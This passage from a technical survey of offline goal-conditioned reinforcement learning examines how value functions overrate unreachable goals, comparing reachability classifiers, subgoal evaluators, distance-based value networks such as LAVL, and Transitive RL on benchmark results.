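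random average = p × success average + (1 − p) × failure average

Rearranging this gives the loss on failures without a single labelled failure. The classifier minimises

p × [average of −log c over successes] + max(0, [average of −log(1 − c) over random pairs] − p × [average of −log(1 − c) over successes])

The first part raises the scores of known successes. The second lowers the scores of random pairs, but first subtracts the part of the loss that comes from successes hidden among them. The maximum keeps the estimated failure loss from going below zero, which can otherwise cause severe overfitting. (The formula in the paper has the sign inside the maximum reversed. Taken literally, it would remove the second part almost entirely, but the plotted scores do fall towards zero, so this is probably a misprint.)

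Suppose that 30% of the known successes and 20% of the random pairs have Q-values in a certain range, and that p = 0.5. Hidden successes then account for 0.5 × 30 = 15 of those 20 percentage points, so the best score is 15/20 = 0.75. A classifier that treated all random pairs as failures and weighted the two groups equally would output 0.6. If every random pair in a range were reachable, that classifier would output only about 0.67, while the corrected score would be 1.

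Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. Yang and Pajarinen set p to 0.5 by hand for every task. In the ten-cell maze, the agent could reach the goal in 64% of the 90 pairs, but recorded steps connect only 17%, so even there it is unclear which of these p should represent. Hidden successes also tend to be farther away than known ones. The 11 in-trajectory pairs in the maze are 1.5 steps apart on average, while the four that need stitching are 3 steps apart. A classifier that learns from short successful trips will tend to give long ones low scores.

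Yang and Pajarinen say they don't need an accurate classifier. They prefer one that errs towards calling goals reachable, because the agent loses a skill when it wrongly ignores a reachable goal.

### From scores to weights

The weight of a random goal g for a recorded step (s, a) is

w(s, a, g) = exp(c(s, a, g)) / average of exp(c(s, a, g′)) over random goals g′

Yang and Pajarinen use exp(c) instead of the simpler c because, with c, a reachable goal with a mistakenly low Q-value could get a weight near zero, and the agent would then hardly train on it. Exp(c) avoids this because it lies between 1 and 2.72 when c lies between 0 and 1.

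It also limits how strongly the method can downweight unreachable goals. If half the random goals are unreachable and the classifier is perfect, these goals still get 27% of the total weight. If 90% are unreachable, they get 77%. Pairs that the data never link therefore remain in training. A reachable goal that wrongly gets a low score also keeps at least 37% of the weight of a goal with a perfect score.

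At cell C, the weighting helps. The recordings contain no way back from D, so a well-trained Q-function gives "right" a low value for goal J and "down" a high one. With perfect scores, "down" gets 73% of the weight. But if the recordings included the step back from D to C, going right first would add only two steps. The classifier would then score both actions as reaching J, and the imitation term would be almost as misleading as before. Yang and Pajarinen intend goals 2 steps and 10 steps away to count about equally, so their weights cannot separate good actions from slightly worse ones.

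### A classifier that depends on the values in doubt

The classifier's only input is the number Q(s, a, g), which it passes through a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters. Positive-unlabeled learning can shift the curve or make it steeper, but pairs with higher Q-values always get higher scores. The classifier therefore cannot score an inflated pair below a reachable pair with the same Q-value.

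To see the effect, treat each value as minus the number of steps and suppose the curve passes 0.5 at −30:

| Goal | Learned value | Score | exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable in 2 steps | −2 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| Reachable in 10 steps | −10 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| Reachable in 60 steps by joining recordings | −60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unreachable, with a correctly low value | −95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unreachable, with an inflated value | −10 | 0.98 | 2.67 |

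A goal with an inflated value gets the same weight as a truly reachable goal ten steps away, while a distant reachable goal gets the same weight as an unreachable one. This makes the method circular, and Yang and Pajarinen acknowledge that it depends on reliable Q-values.

The circularity could help or hurt. An inflated pair gets up to 2.72 times the training weight of an unreachable pair with a low value. If bootstrapping lowers values for unreachable goals, as it does when the recorded steps never lead to a dead end, the extra weight speeds up the correction, and the score falls with the value. If the value is stuck, for example because it depends on the last state of a recording, the extra weight spreads the error to earlier states and trains the policy more on pursuing the unreachable goal. Training alternates between updating the classifier and the Q-function, so early on the classifier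 also depends on values that bootstrapping has not yet corrected.

Yang and Pajarinen did not compare scores with true reachability, which would show which effect is stronger. Their closest check is a picture of a small maze with three types of trajectory. For an agent starting in the top right corner, their method gives low weight to the bottom right area, which the agent can't reach, and higher weight to places it can reach. Another weighting method, which estimates how the data should be distributed, gives high weight to some clearly unreachable positions. The maze is an easy test for the Q-function because the state is just a position and the picture shows a single starting point.

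### Results on robot tasks

Yang and Pajarinen tested six simulated tasks. In two, a robot arm pushes or picks up an object. In the other four, a robot hand turns a block or an egg to a given pose. The data mix expert trajectories with random ones, and each result averages ten training runs. These are scores for TD3+BC, a method with an imitation term, before and after adding the weights:

| Expert share of the data | Pushing | Picking up | Turning a block (HandBlock-Z) | Turning an egg |
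|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 → 34.2 | 28.2 → 31.6 | 32.8 → 49.4 | 34.0 → 48.2 |
| 30% | 11.8 → 30.1 | 16.7 → 26.2 | 23.2 → 27.4 | 26.7 → 31.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 → 28.3 | 3.6 → 23.8 | 17.9 → 17.5 | 7.8 → 20.7 |

The table leaves out the other two block tasks because the paper's two results tables swap those tasks' labels. The paper's tables also differ on several scores for ReBRAC, another method with an imitation term. On HandBlock-Z, ReBRAC does not improve in one table, but its score rises from 28.8 to 35.6 in the other.

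The paper concludes that the benefit shrinks as expert data become scarcer. That holds for HandBlock-Z, but the opposite holds for pushing and picking up, where the gains are by far the largest with 10% expert data. These gains are surprisingly large for weights that differ by at most a factor of 2.72. When nine tenths of the trajectories are random, the imitation term mostly copies useless actions, so even a modest shift in the weights might improve the policy substantially, though the experiments do not isolate the reason.

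MCQ, which restrains the values of unfamiliar actions, gained much less from the weights on the arm tasks. In pushing with 10% expert data, it scored 31.8 without the weights and 33.1 with them. Its unweighted score was higher than the 28.3 that TD3+BC reached with the weights, so on that task, changing how the method handles unfamiliar actions helped more than estimating reachability did. On HandBlock-Z with 50% expert data, however, the weights raised MCQ's score from 18.8 to 28.5.

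This pattern fits the explanation that random goals do harm through imitation, but it provides little evidence about inflation. The paper reports no learned values for unreachable goals. It also doesn't test a classifier that treats random pairs as plain failures, so we can't tell whether positive-unlabeled learning contributed to the gains. Some baselines also look weak. Implicit Q-learning scored 3.0 on pushing, although it was among the better methods in the experiments behind GOAT. The two papers used different data, and they may also have tuned the method differently.

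### Goals that exist only from somewhere else

Zhao and colleagues study agents that choose their own subgoals. A generator network proposes possible future states, and the agent estimates the distance to each one and plans through those that seem to lead quickly to the reward. Inflated values cause the same problem here as false shortcuts did in graph planners, because the planner picks the candidates with the best estimates.

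They sort subgoals (which they call targets) into three kinds and pair each with an error:

| Kind of subgoal | Meaning | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | some policy can get there from the current state | judging it out of reach, or misjudging its distance |
| Nonexistent | no starting point leads there, or it is not a valid state at all | judging it reachable |
| Temporarily unreachable | a real state that the agent cannot get to from where it is now | judging it reachable |

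The main test world, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid with randomly placed lava that ends the episode. The agent must collect a sword and a shield before it touches the monster, or the episode ends without a reward. A picture that shows the agent enclosed by lava, or no agent at all, is a nonexistent subgoal. Because the agent cannot put either item down, a state in which it holds neither is temporarily unreachable once it has both. In one example, an agent with both items plans a route through such a state because the route looks shorter.

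The agent can hold no items, only the sword, only the shield, or both, which divides the states into four classes. It can move from the first class to the second in only nine of the 16 ordered pairs, counting pairs where both classes are the same. If the classes were equally common, the items alone would make the second state unreachable from the first in 44% of random pairs of states.

These categories depend on the environment rather than the data. In the ten-cell maze, F counts as reachable from A even though no recording connects them. Y counts as temporarily unreachable because an agent already inside the sealed room could get there.

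### Training pairs decide which errors survive

Zhao and colleagues train a separate evaluator to estimate the number of steps to a subgoal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the rule:

steps(s, g) ← 1 + steps(s′, g)

The last term is 0 if the agent has reached g, and infinity if the episode has ended anywhere else. The evaluator outputs probabilities for 16 ranges of distance, much as the 2019 graph planner did. The agent discards subgoals that the evaluator rates as unreachable, or replaces its own distance estimates with the evaluator's.

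For an unreachable subgoal, each update adds a step, so the estimate grows towards infinity. An infinite estimate can be wrong when a recording stops only because time ran out, since the robot could have carried on. SwordShieldMonster mostly avoids this problem because lava and the monster end the episode itself, which makes infinity the correct estimate.

The rule corrects only the pairs that training includes, so the source of the goals decides which errors remain:

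| Goals drawn from | What the evaluator can learn | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Later states in the same episode | distances along recorded routes | states it has already left behind, other episodes, nonexistent states |
| Any state in the same episode | also that some earlier states are now out of reach | other episodes, long distances if episodes are short, nonexistent states |
| Any remembered state from the same task | temporarily unreachable and distant goals | nonexistent states |
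| The generator's own proposals | nonexistent states, and unreachable ones that the generator happens to propose | temporarily unreachable states that it rarely proposes |

Suppose the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Sampling within episodes never pairs a sword-only state with a shield-only state, so the evaluator isn't trained on the distance between them and may underestimate it because the two states can look very similar. Sampling across episodes includes this pair, so training can raise the estimated distance.

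This supports keeping random goals in offline training, as OGBench's standard sampler does. That sampler doesn't include goals proposed by a generator, but an offline learner could add them, because relabeling a recorded step with a generated goal requires no new trials.

The drawback would be more serious offline, however. For an agent at A with goal F, the recorded steps stop at D. If a learner treated the end of the recording as the end of the episode, it would learn that F is infinitely far away; otherwise, it would never correct its initial guess of the distance from D to F.

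### How often the planners went wrong

Zhao and colleagues trained agents for 1.5 million steps on 50 grids of 12 × 12 cells, then tested them on new grids with lower and higher lava densities. They computed the true distances with dynamic programming, an exact method for small worlds, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

With Skipper, a planner that searches a graph of proposed subgoals, about 3% of the proposed subgoals were nonexistent and about 5% were temporarily unreachable. Zhao and colleagues plot how often the planner committed to such subgoals over the course of training, but give no percentages in the text. They report that adding the evaluator significantly reduced commitments to both kinds. The evaluator's distance errors for unreachable subgoals were also much smaller than those of Skipper's own estimates, and success on the new grids improved.

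Even if only 8% of proposed subgoals are unreachable, 22% of randomly assembled plans with three subgoals would contain at least one. LEAP, another planner in the study, evolves a population of 512 such plans and keeps those that look shortest, so it favours plans with overrated subgoals. LEAP failed so often on the 12 × 12 grids that its results were hard to analyse, and Zhao and colleagues reduced the grids to 8 × 8. In a simpler world where the agent starts with both items, adding the evaluator made LEAP choose significantly fewer nonexistent subgoals and succeed more often.

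The experiments also compared mixtures of training goals, each taking half its goals from the same episode. Using more of the generator's proposals reduced Skipper's errors on nonexistent subgoals and how often it committed to them. Using more goals from other episodes had the same effect for temporarily unreachable subgoals. These are the main difficulty in SwordShieldMonster, where Skipper had the best success on new grids with the mixture that included goals from other episodes. In the simpler world, it did best with the mixture that included generated goals. LEAP did best with generated goals even in SwordShieldMonster, probably because they improved its distance estimates for reachable subgoals.

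Since the true distances are known, these experiments can also measure whether learning to reject unreachable goals worsens the estimates for reachable ones. Training on distant or invented goals leaves fewer updates for nearby reachable goals, which matter most when the agent acts. Generated goals appeared to make Skipper's distance estimates for reachable subgoals worse, but they greatly improved LEAP's. Goals from other episodes improved Skipper's estimates for distant reachable subgoals, so training on unreachable goals did not always make the evaluator reject more reachable ones. One limitation is that the evaluator measures distance under the agent's current policy, so it may treat a subgoal as infeasible even if a better policy could reach it. Zhao and colleagues compute the true distances in the same way, so they do not count this as an error.

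Zhao and colleagues also added the evaluator to two methods that learn from imagined experience, with mixed results. In Dyna, which improves its values by training on imagined next states, they skipped an update whenever the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance that the imagined state was one step away. The learned values came closer to the exact optimum, and performance improved. In DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences, the gain was negligible after 100,000 steps of training on Atari video games. They suspect that the agent's internal description of states had not yet stabilised, but lacked the computing resources for longer runs.

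### The link to goal misgeneralisation

Zhao and colleagues connect their results to goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. They summarise it as when an agent "competently pursues a problematic target" and regard it as a form of delusional behaviour. This description fits the agent that holds both items but heads for a state in which it holds neither. That agent may move well and avoid lava while following a plan it cannot complete.

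In the thesis, Zhao is more cautious about the connection and says the work did not start from this perspective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish failures of capability, where an agent is bad at achieving its goal, from failures of the goal itself. Zhao argues that better estimates of reachability reduce both. Judging whether a subgoal is reachable requires knowing what the agent can do, and correct judgements also make the agent less likely to adopt a bad subgoal.

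The two problems nevertheless have different causes. In goal misgeneralisation, training has given the agent the wrong goal. Suppose a robot always finds its charger at the end of a corridor and learns to go to the end of the corridor. If someone moves the charger, the robot still goes to the end of the corridor, and its estimate of the distance may be accurate. Correcting its distance estimates would not change its behaviour. In offline goal-reaching, the user supplies the goal and the agent pursues it but overestimates how easily it can get there. With accurate values, the agent would either find the real route or recognise that none exists.

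Agents that choose their own subgoals come closer to goal misgeneralisation, because they can pursue a place no user asked for. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, though, the agent keeps the correct final goal of defeating the monster and adopts the bad subgoal only because it misjudges the distance. A two-level offline method such as HIQL could fail in the same way if its upper policy picked a waypoint with an inflated value.

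## 2026: How network structure spreads high values to the wrong states

Penalties and reachability scores both treat inflation as a result of which state-goal pairs the learner trains on. Kang and colleagues trace much of it to the value network. An ordinary network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and points just either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates, so a high value on one side spreads to the other. They call this overgeneralisation, and it can inflate values even when the recordings connect the state to the goal by a long route.

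### High values on the far side of a wall

Suppose a goal lies close to a wall in an ant maze. An ant on the goal's side is five steps away, and an ant in the same pose on the other side has to walk 200 steps to get around the wall. With −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the correct values are −4.9 and −86.6. Of the 29 numbers that describe the ant, only its position differs, so the network's output has to drop by 82 points over a tiny change in its input. Networks usually learn gradual changes more easily than abrupt ones. If the network outputs −30 on the far side, that value corresponds to a goal about 35 steps away, and an ant that follows the values walks up to the wall and stays there.

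Bootstrapping counteracts this error because no recorded step leads through the wall, so repeated updates lower the values on the far side. But it also spreads the error back to the states leading up to the wall. The outcome depends on how strongly the network links the values on the two sides.

Kang and colleagues mapped the learned values across the floor of OGBench's large ant maze, using the stitch data. GCIVL with an ordinary network gave high values to states that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when walls stood between them. Quasimetric RL's values instead fell with distance along the corridors. Two other bootstrapping methods with ordinary networks made the same error as GCIVL, as did the usual form of contrastive RL, which takes the inner product of two vectors. A version of contrastive RL that measures the distance between the vectors showed little of this error,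 but its scores varied irregularly over the whole maze.

Töpperwien and colleagues provide some independent support. In their plot for the medium ant maze, the scores of GCIVL and GCIQL fell smoothly as straight-line distance to the goal increased. Leakage would produce this pattern, but accurate values would look broadly similar, since places farther apart usually have longer routes between them.

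### Swapping the network and the objective

Quasimetric RL differs from GCIVL in both its network and its training objective, so either could explain the better map. Kang and colleagues trained all four combinations:

| Training objective | Ordinary network | Interval quasimetric network |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL's bootstrapping | values leak through walls | much less leakage |
| Quasimetric RL's maximisation | unstable, no useful values | values follow the corridors |

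In the top row, changing the network while keeping the same objective and data removes most of the leakage. Kang and colleagues conclude that quasimetric RL's advantage comes from its network and not its objective. The bottom row is weaker evidence for this. An ordinary network doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so nothing in quasimetric RL's objective keeps that network's longer distances down. The ordinary network's failure shows that the objective depends on the quasimetric network, but not how an ordinary network generalises with an objective that suits it.

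The maps cover one maze and four distinct goals, and Kang and colleagues judge them by eye, without computing the error against true distances. The maps show that values can be too high when the real route is long. Every goal was reachable, so they don't show how any of the networks would value an unreachable one.

The success rates in mazes only partly match the maps. The interval network improved GCIVL, but quasimetric RL still did better. In manipulation, success rates were near zero when either network was trained with quasimetric RL's objective. GCIVL learned with both networks, though it tended to do worse with the interval network. The collapse therefore depends on the objective, and Kang and colleagues conclude that learning across different kinds of task needs bootstrapping. Tuning does not seem to prevent it. Töpperwien and colleagues tried 64 combinations of learning rate and advantage-weighting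 temperature, and quasimetric RL's best success rates were 18% with one cube and 22% in the scene with a drawer, a window and a cube.

Straight-line distance is also less informative in manipulation, where a robot arm has to reach and grip an object before the object moves. Töpperwien and colleagues counted how often a recorded step brought the ant, or the object, closer to its position in a later state on the same trajectory. In the ant mazes, 63% to 67% of steps did so, compared with 31% in the one-cube task and 26% in the scene task. A network that avoids spreading high values through walls may therefore have little to correct in the manipulation tasks.

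### A distance between two encodings

Kang and colleagues designed a network, the Latent Alignment Network, that computes the value as

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖

where φ_S encodes the state and φ_G encodes the goal, each as a list of 64 numbers, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. Nearby places can have distant encodings, so closeness on the floor need not imply a similar value.

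The formula suggests why this might reduce leakage. For any two states and any goal,

|V(s₁, g) − V(s₂, g)| ≤ ‖φ_S(s₁) − φ_S(s₂)‖.

In the wall example, fitting the values −4.9 and −86.6 forces the encodings of the two ants to be at least 81.7 apart. Every goal uses the same state encodings, so learning about the wall from one goal also separates the two sides for other goals. Two points that are far apart can still be equally far from a third, so this separation does not guarantee correct values for the other goals, and the evidence for the design comes from experiments.

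Using separate encoders lets the distance from s to g differ from the distance from g to s. They also free the network from the triangle inequality, which Kang and colleagues consider an advantage for bootstrapping. But a looser inequality still holds. Writing d for −V, and for any states s and t and any goals w and g,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(t, w) + d(t, g).

If s and t can both reach w quickly, and t can also reach g quickly, then the network must assign a short distance from s to g. In the ten-cell maze, H reaches J in one step, while A reaches J in four and D in three. If the network gets those three values right, the distance from H to D is at most 1 + 3.94 + 2.97 = 7.91. No recording leads from H to D, so quasimetric RL treats D as unreachable from H. D is actually two steps from H, so in this case the inequality prevents an error by keeping the distance finite.

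When steps cannot be undone, the same inequality inflates values. Suppose a robot holding an intact glass can put it in a cupboard in 5 steps, or break it and sweep the pieces into a bin in 12. If the glass is already broken, sweeping the pieces into the bin takes 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, the inequality caps the distance from the broken glass to the intact glass in the cupboard at 4.90 + 11.36 + 9.56 = 25.8, but the correct distance is 100 because the goal is impossible. Training cannot make all four values accurate in this network, whereas a quasimetric network can represent them. OGBench's success rates would not reveal this error because they are measured only on reachable goals.

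### Smoothing values along recorded steps

The full method, Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL), trains this network with GCIVL's bootstrapping and has no penalty on random goals. It does add a term that discourages sudden changes in value along recorded steps:

average of max(0, [V(s, g) − V(s′, g)]² − δ²)

over recorded steps from s to s′ and random goals g. The threshold is δ = 1 + (1 − γ)|V̄|, where V̄ is the average value in the training batch. When steps can be undone, one step can change the correct value by at most 1. The threshold is slightly looser, for example 1.5 if γ = 0.999 and the average value is −500. A recorded step that changes the value by 1.2 then costs nothing, while one that changes it from −40 to −45 costs 25 − 2.25 = 22.75.

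This term does not smooth values across a wall, because no recorded step crosses one. But it does resist a correct sudden drop along a recorded step. For example, when a step breaks the glass, the value of the cupboard goal should fall from about −5 to −100.

The smoothing did not help everywhere. In the giant point maze with stitch data, success rose from 28% without it to 91% at the best strength Kang and colleagues tried. In the giant humanoid maze, the strongest setting lowered success from 80% to 57%. They left the smoothing term out for the humanoid mazes and the cube tasks.

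LAVL takes its two-level policy from HIQL, with waypoints 10 steps ahead in manipulation, 25 in the point and ant mazes, and 100 in the humanoid mazes. It represents each waypoint as ten numbers that depend only on the waypoint, whereas in HIQL's code they also depend on the current state. LAVL's goal encoder takes the same ten numbers as input, so the value function and both policies share one representation of goals.

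### Results on OGBench

Kang and colleagues ran LAVL eight times on each of 22 datasets. The comparison below includes CGCIVL as they reran it, and OTA, a 2025 method that adds a separate upper-level value function to HIQL and bootstraps it over several steps at a time. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Dataset | HIQL | CGCIVL, rerun | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 47 | 52 | 95 |
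| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 65 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 2 | 8 | 37 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 12 | 10 | 92 | 83 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 28 | 20 | 57 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 3 | 15 | 79 | 80 |
| One cube | 15 | 23 | 9 | 83 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 7 | 3 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 38 | 56 | 30 | 88 |

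LAVL had the best or joint best result on 20 of the 22. OTA beat it in the large and giant humanoid mazes with navigate data. LAVL's average success fell from 94% in medium mazes to 85% in giant ones, a much smaller decline than CGCIVL's. Good results on stitch data evidently don't require a penalty on random goals when the network generalises well.

The count of 20 depends on how CGCIVL was run. CGCIVL's published results, which use a different policy set-up on some tasks, are higher than LAVL's in the large point maze with stitch data (98% against 87%) and slightly higher with one and two cubes. If those results are used, LAVL leads on 17.

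Kang and colleagues also tuned several settings for each environment, and the upper policy's temperature for each dataset. With the expectile and both temperatures fixed, success over three runs fell to 72% in the giant ant maze with stitch data and to 53% in the large humanoid one, but changed little on most other datasets. In a separate test on six datasets, LAVL outperformed HIQL throughout when both had the same amount of tuning, up to 200 policy evaluations.

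### How much the network contributes

To isolate the network's contribution, Kang and colleagues replaced it within LAVL and kept everything else the same. They tried the interval network, a second quasimetric design called MRN, which adds a one-way term to a symmetric distance, and a symmetric distance from a single encoder. These are each network's best success rates over three strengths of the smoothing term:

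| Dataset | Two encoders | Interval | MRN | Single encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 91 | 45 | 29 | 46 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 78 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 80 | 80 | 75 | 83 |
| One cube | 79 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 87 | 26 | 31 | 14 |

All four networks did about equally well in the ant and humanoid mazes, so the benefit there comes from computing the value as a distance, not from using two encoders. The two-encoder design is clearly better in the point maze and in manipulation. Kang and colleagues' maps show leakage only in a maze, so they do not explain the advantage in manipulation. Replacing the distance with a product of the two encodings reduced success from 80% to 0% in the giant humanoid maze and from 79% to 64% in the one-cube task, so separate encoders alone are not enough.

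Another test measured how consistently the values rose along expert routes. The score is the share of pairs of states on a route in which the later state has the higher value, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. As the discount factor approached 1, which long routes require, the scores of ordinary networks fell, in some cases close to 0.5, while the two-encoder network's scores stayed high.

This score can be high even when the values contain serious errors. In the seven-cell corridor from the work on false peaks, where cell 3 has a learned value of 0.85, only two of the 21 pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.90. Yet an agent that follows the values never gets past cell 3. The score also covers only the states on the expert's route, not those behind a wall.

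### Wrong values or poor use of them

Kang and colleagues call overgeneralisation a fundamental bottleneck in learning to reach goals. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) had already found that how a method extracts its policy, and how well that policy generalises to new states, can limit offline learning just as much. Kang and colleagues' own experiments give some support to both sides. They added the new network and the two-level policy to GCIVL separately and then together:

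| Dataset | GCIVL | New network only | Two levels only (HIQL) | Both (LAVL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 16 | 52 | 91 | 92 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 1 | 65 | 83 |
| One cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 79 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 42 | 64 | 38 | 87 |

On navigate data, most of the improvement comes from picking nearby waypoints. In the giant maze, better value estimates barely helped without them, as expected given the weak signal for distant goals.

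On stitch data, the network seems to matter far more. In the giant ant maze, HIQL reached a 2% success rate, while LAVL reached 68% even without the smoothing term. Some of this gap may come from the settings, since HIQL kept its standard ones while LAVL used a discount factor of 0.999 and more random goals. But ordinary networks could not have used such a high discount factor well, judging by their order scores. The ablation is less reliable for the scene task because the paper's tables give HIQL's success rate as 38% in one place and 69% in another.

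Töpperwien and colleagues' tuning results also differ between mazes and manipulation. They used the same advantage-weighted policy training for every method and ran each of the 64 settings with five random seeds. In the large ant maze, GCIVL's best success rate was 17%, close to its standard benchmark score. Tuning the learning rate and temperature did not fix this, so something else must limit its performance, possibly its values or the weak signal for distant goals. With one cube, tuning raised GCIVL from 53% to 91%, above LAVL's 83%. In the scene task, a tuned GCIQL reached 87%, about the same as LAVL. These figures are not directly comparable with OGBench scores, because they come from the best of 64 settings and training restarted several times from the best checkpoint so far. But they suggest tuning accounts for part of LAVL's lead over ordinary networks in manipulation.

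Changing only how the policy uses the values also helped. When Töpperwien and colleagues trained GCIQL's policy to raise Q directly, with an imitation term, its best success rate in the medium ant maze rose from 70% to 82% with almost the same amount of training. Contrastive RL's best rate rose from 83% to 99%, but with about 3.5 times as many training steps.

Their measurements of the values cannot settle the dispute. The main one checks whether a recorded step looks more useful for reaching a later state on the same trajectory than for reaching a random goal. When they trained GCIVL on the one-cube task with targets that looked three or five steps ahead instead of one, this measure improved, but the best success rate fell from 91% to 71% and 66% respectively. The measure compares different goals for the same action, but a policy has to compare different actions for the same goal, so values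 that do well on the measure can still favour the wrong actions.

*Dual Advantage Fields* makes a related argument about the gap between values and actions. Before a robot arm can move a cube to its target, the gripper must reach the cube, which may be in the opposite direction. For gripper positions around a cube, OTA's upper policy pointed towards the final target, while the paper's own method pointed towards the cube. The method computes V(s, g) as the product of a state vector and a goal vector. A second network predicts how an action changes the state vector, and the action scores higher the more this change points along the goal vector. The policy trains on this score, though the method also learns action-value networks to fit V. The paper notes that an error in the goal vector can reverse the ranking of actions.

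Another explanation is that the policy fails to reuse in one place what it learned in another. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, group waypoints by the actions needed to reach them, so that turning a corner is the same skill wherever the corner is. In one version of their method, the lower-level value depends only on the difference between waypoint and state. As they acknowledge, the network must then give two places separated by a wall the same value as two places the same distance and direction apart in the open. Sharing values this way evidently hurt in the giant point maze with navigate data, where that version reached 16% against 55% for HIQL, but helped in the 4 × 4 button puzzle, where it reached 88% against 49%.

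Wibault and colleagues also argue that a two-level agent needs two value functions, whereas Kang and colleagues found that LAVL did better with one than with two. But the lower function in their two-function version was HIQL's ordinary network, so the comparison does not show how two well-designed functions would perform. When Wibault and colleagues tested HIQL with two functions, it succeeded more often than the original in the giant ant maze but less often in the 4 × 4 puzzle. Both groups found some benefit in letting policy training shape the description of waypoints, though for LAVL the gain was slight and limited to mazes.

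### Better generalisation and goals outside the data

The 22 datasets used to test LAVL do not include the button puzzles, which have the clearest cases of reachable goals missing from the data. Wibault and colleagues did test the puzzles, but none of the six methods they compared exceeded 18% success on the 4 × 6 version. Their own methods reached 14% and 9%, against 13% for GCIQL, so the design that worked well in the 4 × 4 puzzle gave no advantage there.

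A value function that generalises better can still help with a goal that is not in the data if the goal and the route to it both resemble recorded ones, as with K in the ten-cell maze.

Goal F is harder because no recording uses the opening between D and E. An ordinary network might give D a high value for goal F because the two cells are close, and the agent would then step through the opening and succeed. A network that has learned to follow recorded routes has no data that distinguishes this opening from a wall. Preventing high values from spreading through walls can therefore also stop the agent from trying real openings.

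## 2026: Lucky transitions and state-goal pairs that never receive an update

When high values spread through a wall, the error comes from the network, and a better network can remove it. Random transitions cause a different overestimate, which comes from the update rule. Some rules give an action that sometimes succeeds by luck the value it would have if it always succeeded. The clearest case is a family of methods that compute the values of long routes by joining shorter ones. These methods also leave most state-goal pairs without a training target.

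### Joining two halves of a route

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use the 1/0 scale, where adding distances means multiplying values. The triangle inequality becomes

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

for any intermediate state w, with equality when w lies on a shortest route. This gives an update rule. The value is 1 if s is the goal and γ if a single step leads there. Otherwise it is the largest product V(s, w) × V(w, g) over all w. The idea goes back to Leslie Pack Kaelbling's work of 1993, the first on goal-conditioned learning.

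Ordinary bootstrapping needs 1,000 rounds of updates to learn the value of a goal 1,000 steps away. Joining two half-length paths instead doubles the distance covered with each round. Once all one-step values are right, the first round corrects the two-step values, the second corrects the four-step values, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. In general, a goal T steps away needs about log₂ T rounds, and using fewer rounds should reduce accumulated error.

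This count assumes that w lies in the middle. Transitive RL instead picks w at random between the state and the goal. Park and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds is then at most log T / log(4/3), because the longer piece is on average no more than three quarters of the whole. For 1,000 steps, the bound is about 24 rounds.

In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) argue that in the worst case, the chain of dependent value estimates in Transitive RL still grows linearly with distance. If every random split cut off a single step, a 1,000-step value would depend on a chain of 999 others. Transitive RL also updates long and short distances in no particular order, so a long-distance value often depends on short-distance values that are still wrong. Jeon and Lee's method splits each recorded segment at its midpoint, keeps halving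 the pieces until only single steps remain, and trains on them from shortest to longest. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, it raised the best average score from 55 to 64.

### Why the joint must lie on the same trajectory

A learner that stores exact values in a table can safely try every state as w. With a network, the maximum tends to select the state whose values are most overestimated. In the ten-cell maze, the correct product for the impossible goal Y is 0 for every w. But a single w with both values wrongly estimated at 0.9 gives a product of 0.81, which puts Y 21 steps from A.

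Transitive RL therefore considers only states w that lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory, so both halves of the route are in the data. It also replaces the maximum with expectile regression at κ = 0.7. Park and colleagues argue that a state drawn from the whole dataset is rarely on a sensible route, and that finding the few good ones would take a much higher κ, which makes training unstable. When they drew w from the whole dataset, success fell substantially.

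They tested the method on three long tasks with datasets of a billion transitions. These are success rates in percent:

| Task | One-step bootstrapping | Regression on recorded distances | Quasimetric RL | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 3 | 79 |
| 4 × 5 button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 0 | 97 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 0 | 51 |

Two older methods that look for w outside the trajectory scored between 0% and 2%. In the humanoid maze, Transitive RL did no better than learning the recorded distances, so joining halves helped only in the puzzles. The amount of data may also have mattered, since a billion transitions can include many more of the 4 × 6 puzzle's configurations than the standard dataset does.

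### The value of the luckiest route

The rule gives every recorded transition the value γ, as if the agent could make that transition at will. In a stochastic environment, the agent chooses only the action, and the next state is partly random.

A move from one state to another is possible if some action has any chance of producing it, and L is the smallest number of possible moves that leads from s to g. Chowdhury and colleagues' first proposition assumes that the recordings contain every possible move. Repeated updates then raise the value to γ^L, the value of a route on which every random event goes in the agent's favor. This is never below the true optimum, and it equals the optimum only if some policy is certain to arrive in exactly L steps, as in a deterministic world.

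More data cannot close the gap, because the rule does not depend on how often each outcome occurred. In practice more data could even widen it, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain an outcome that happens once in 100,000 attempts.

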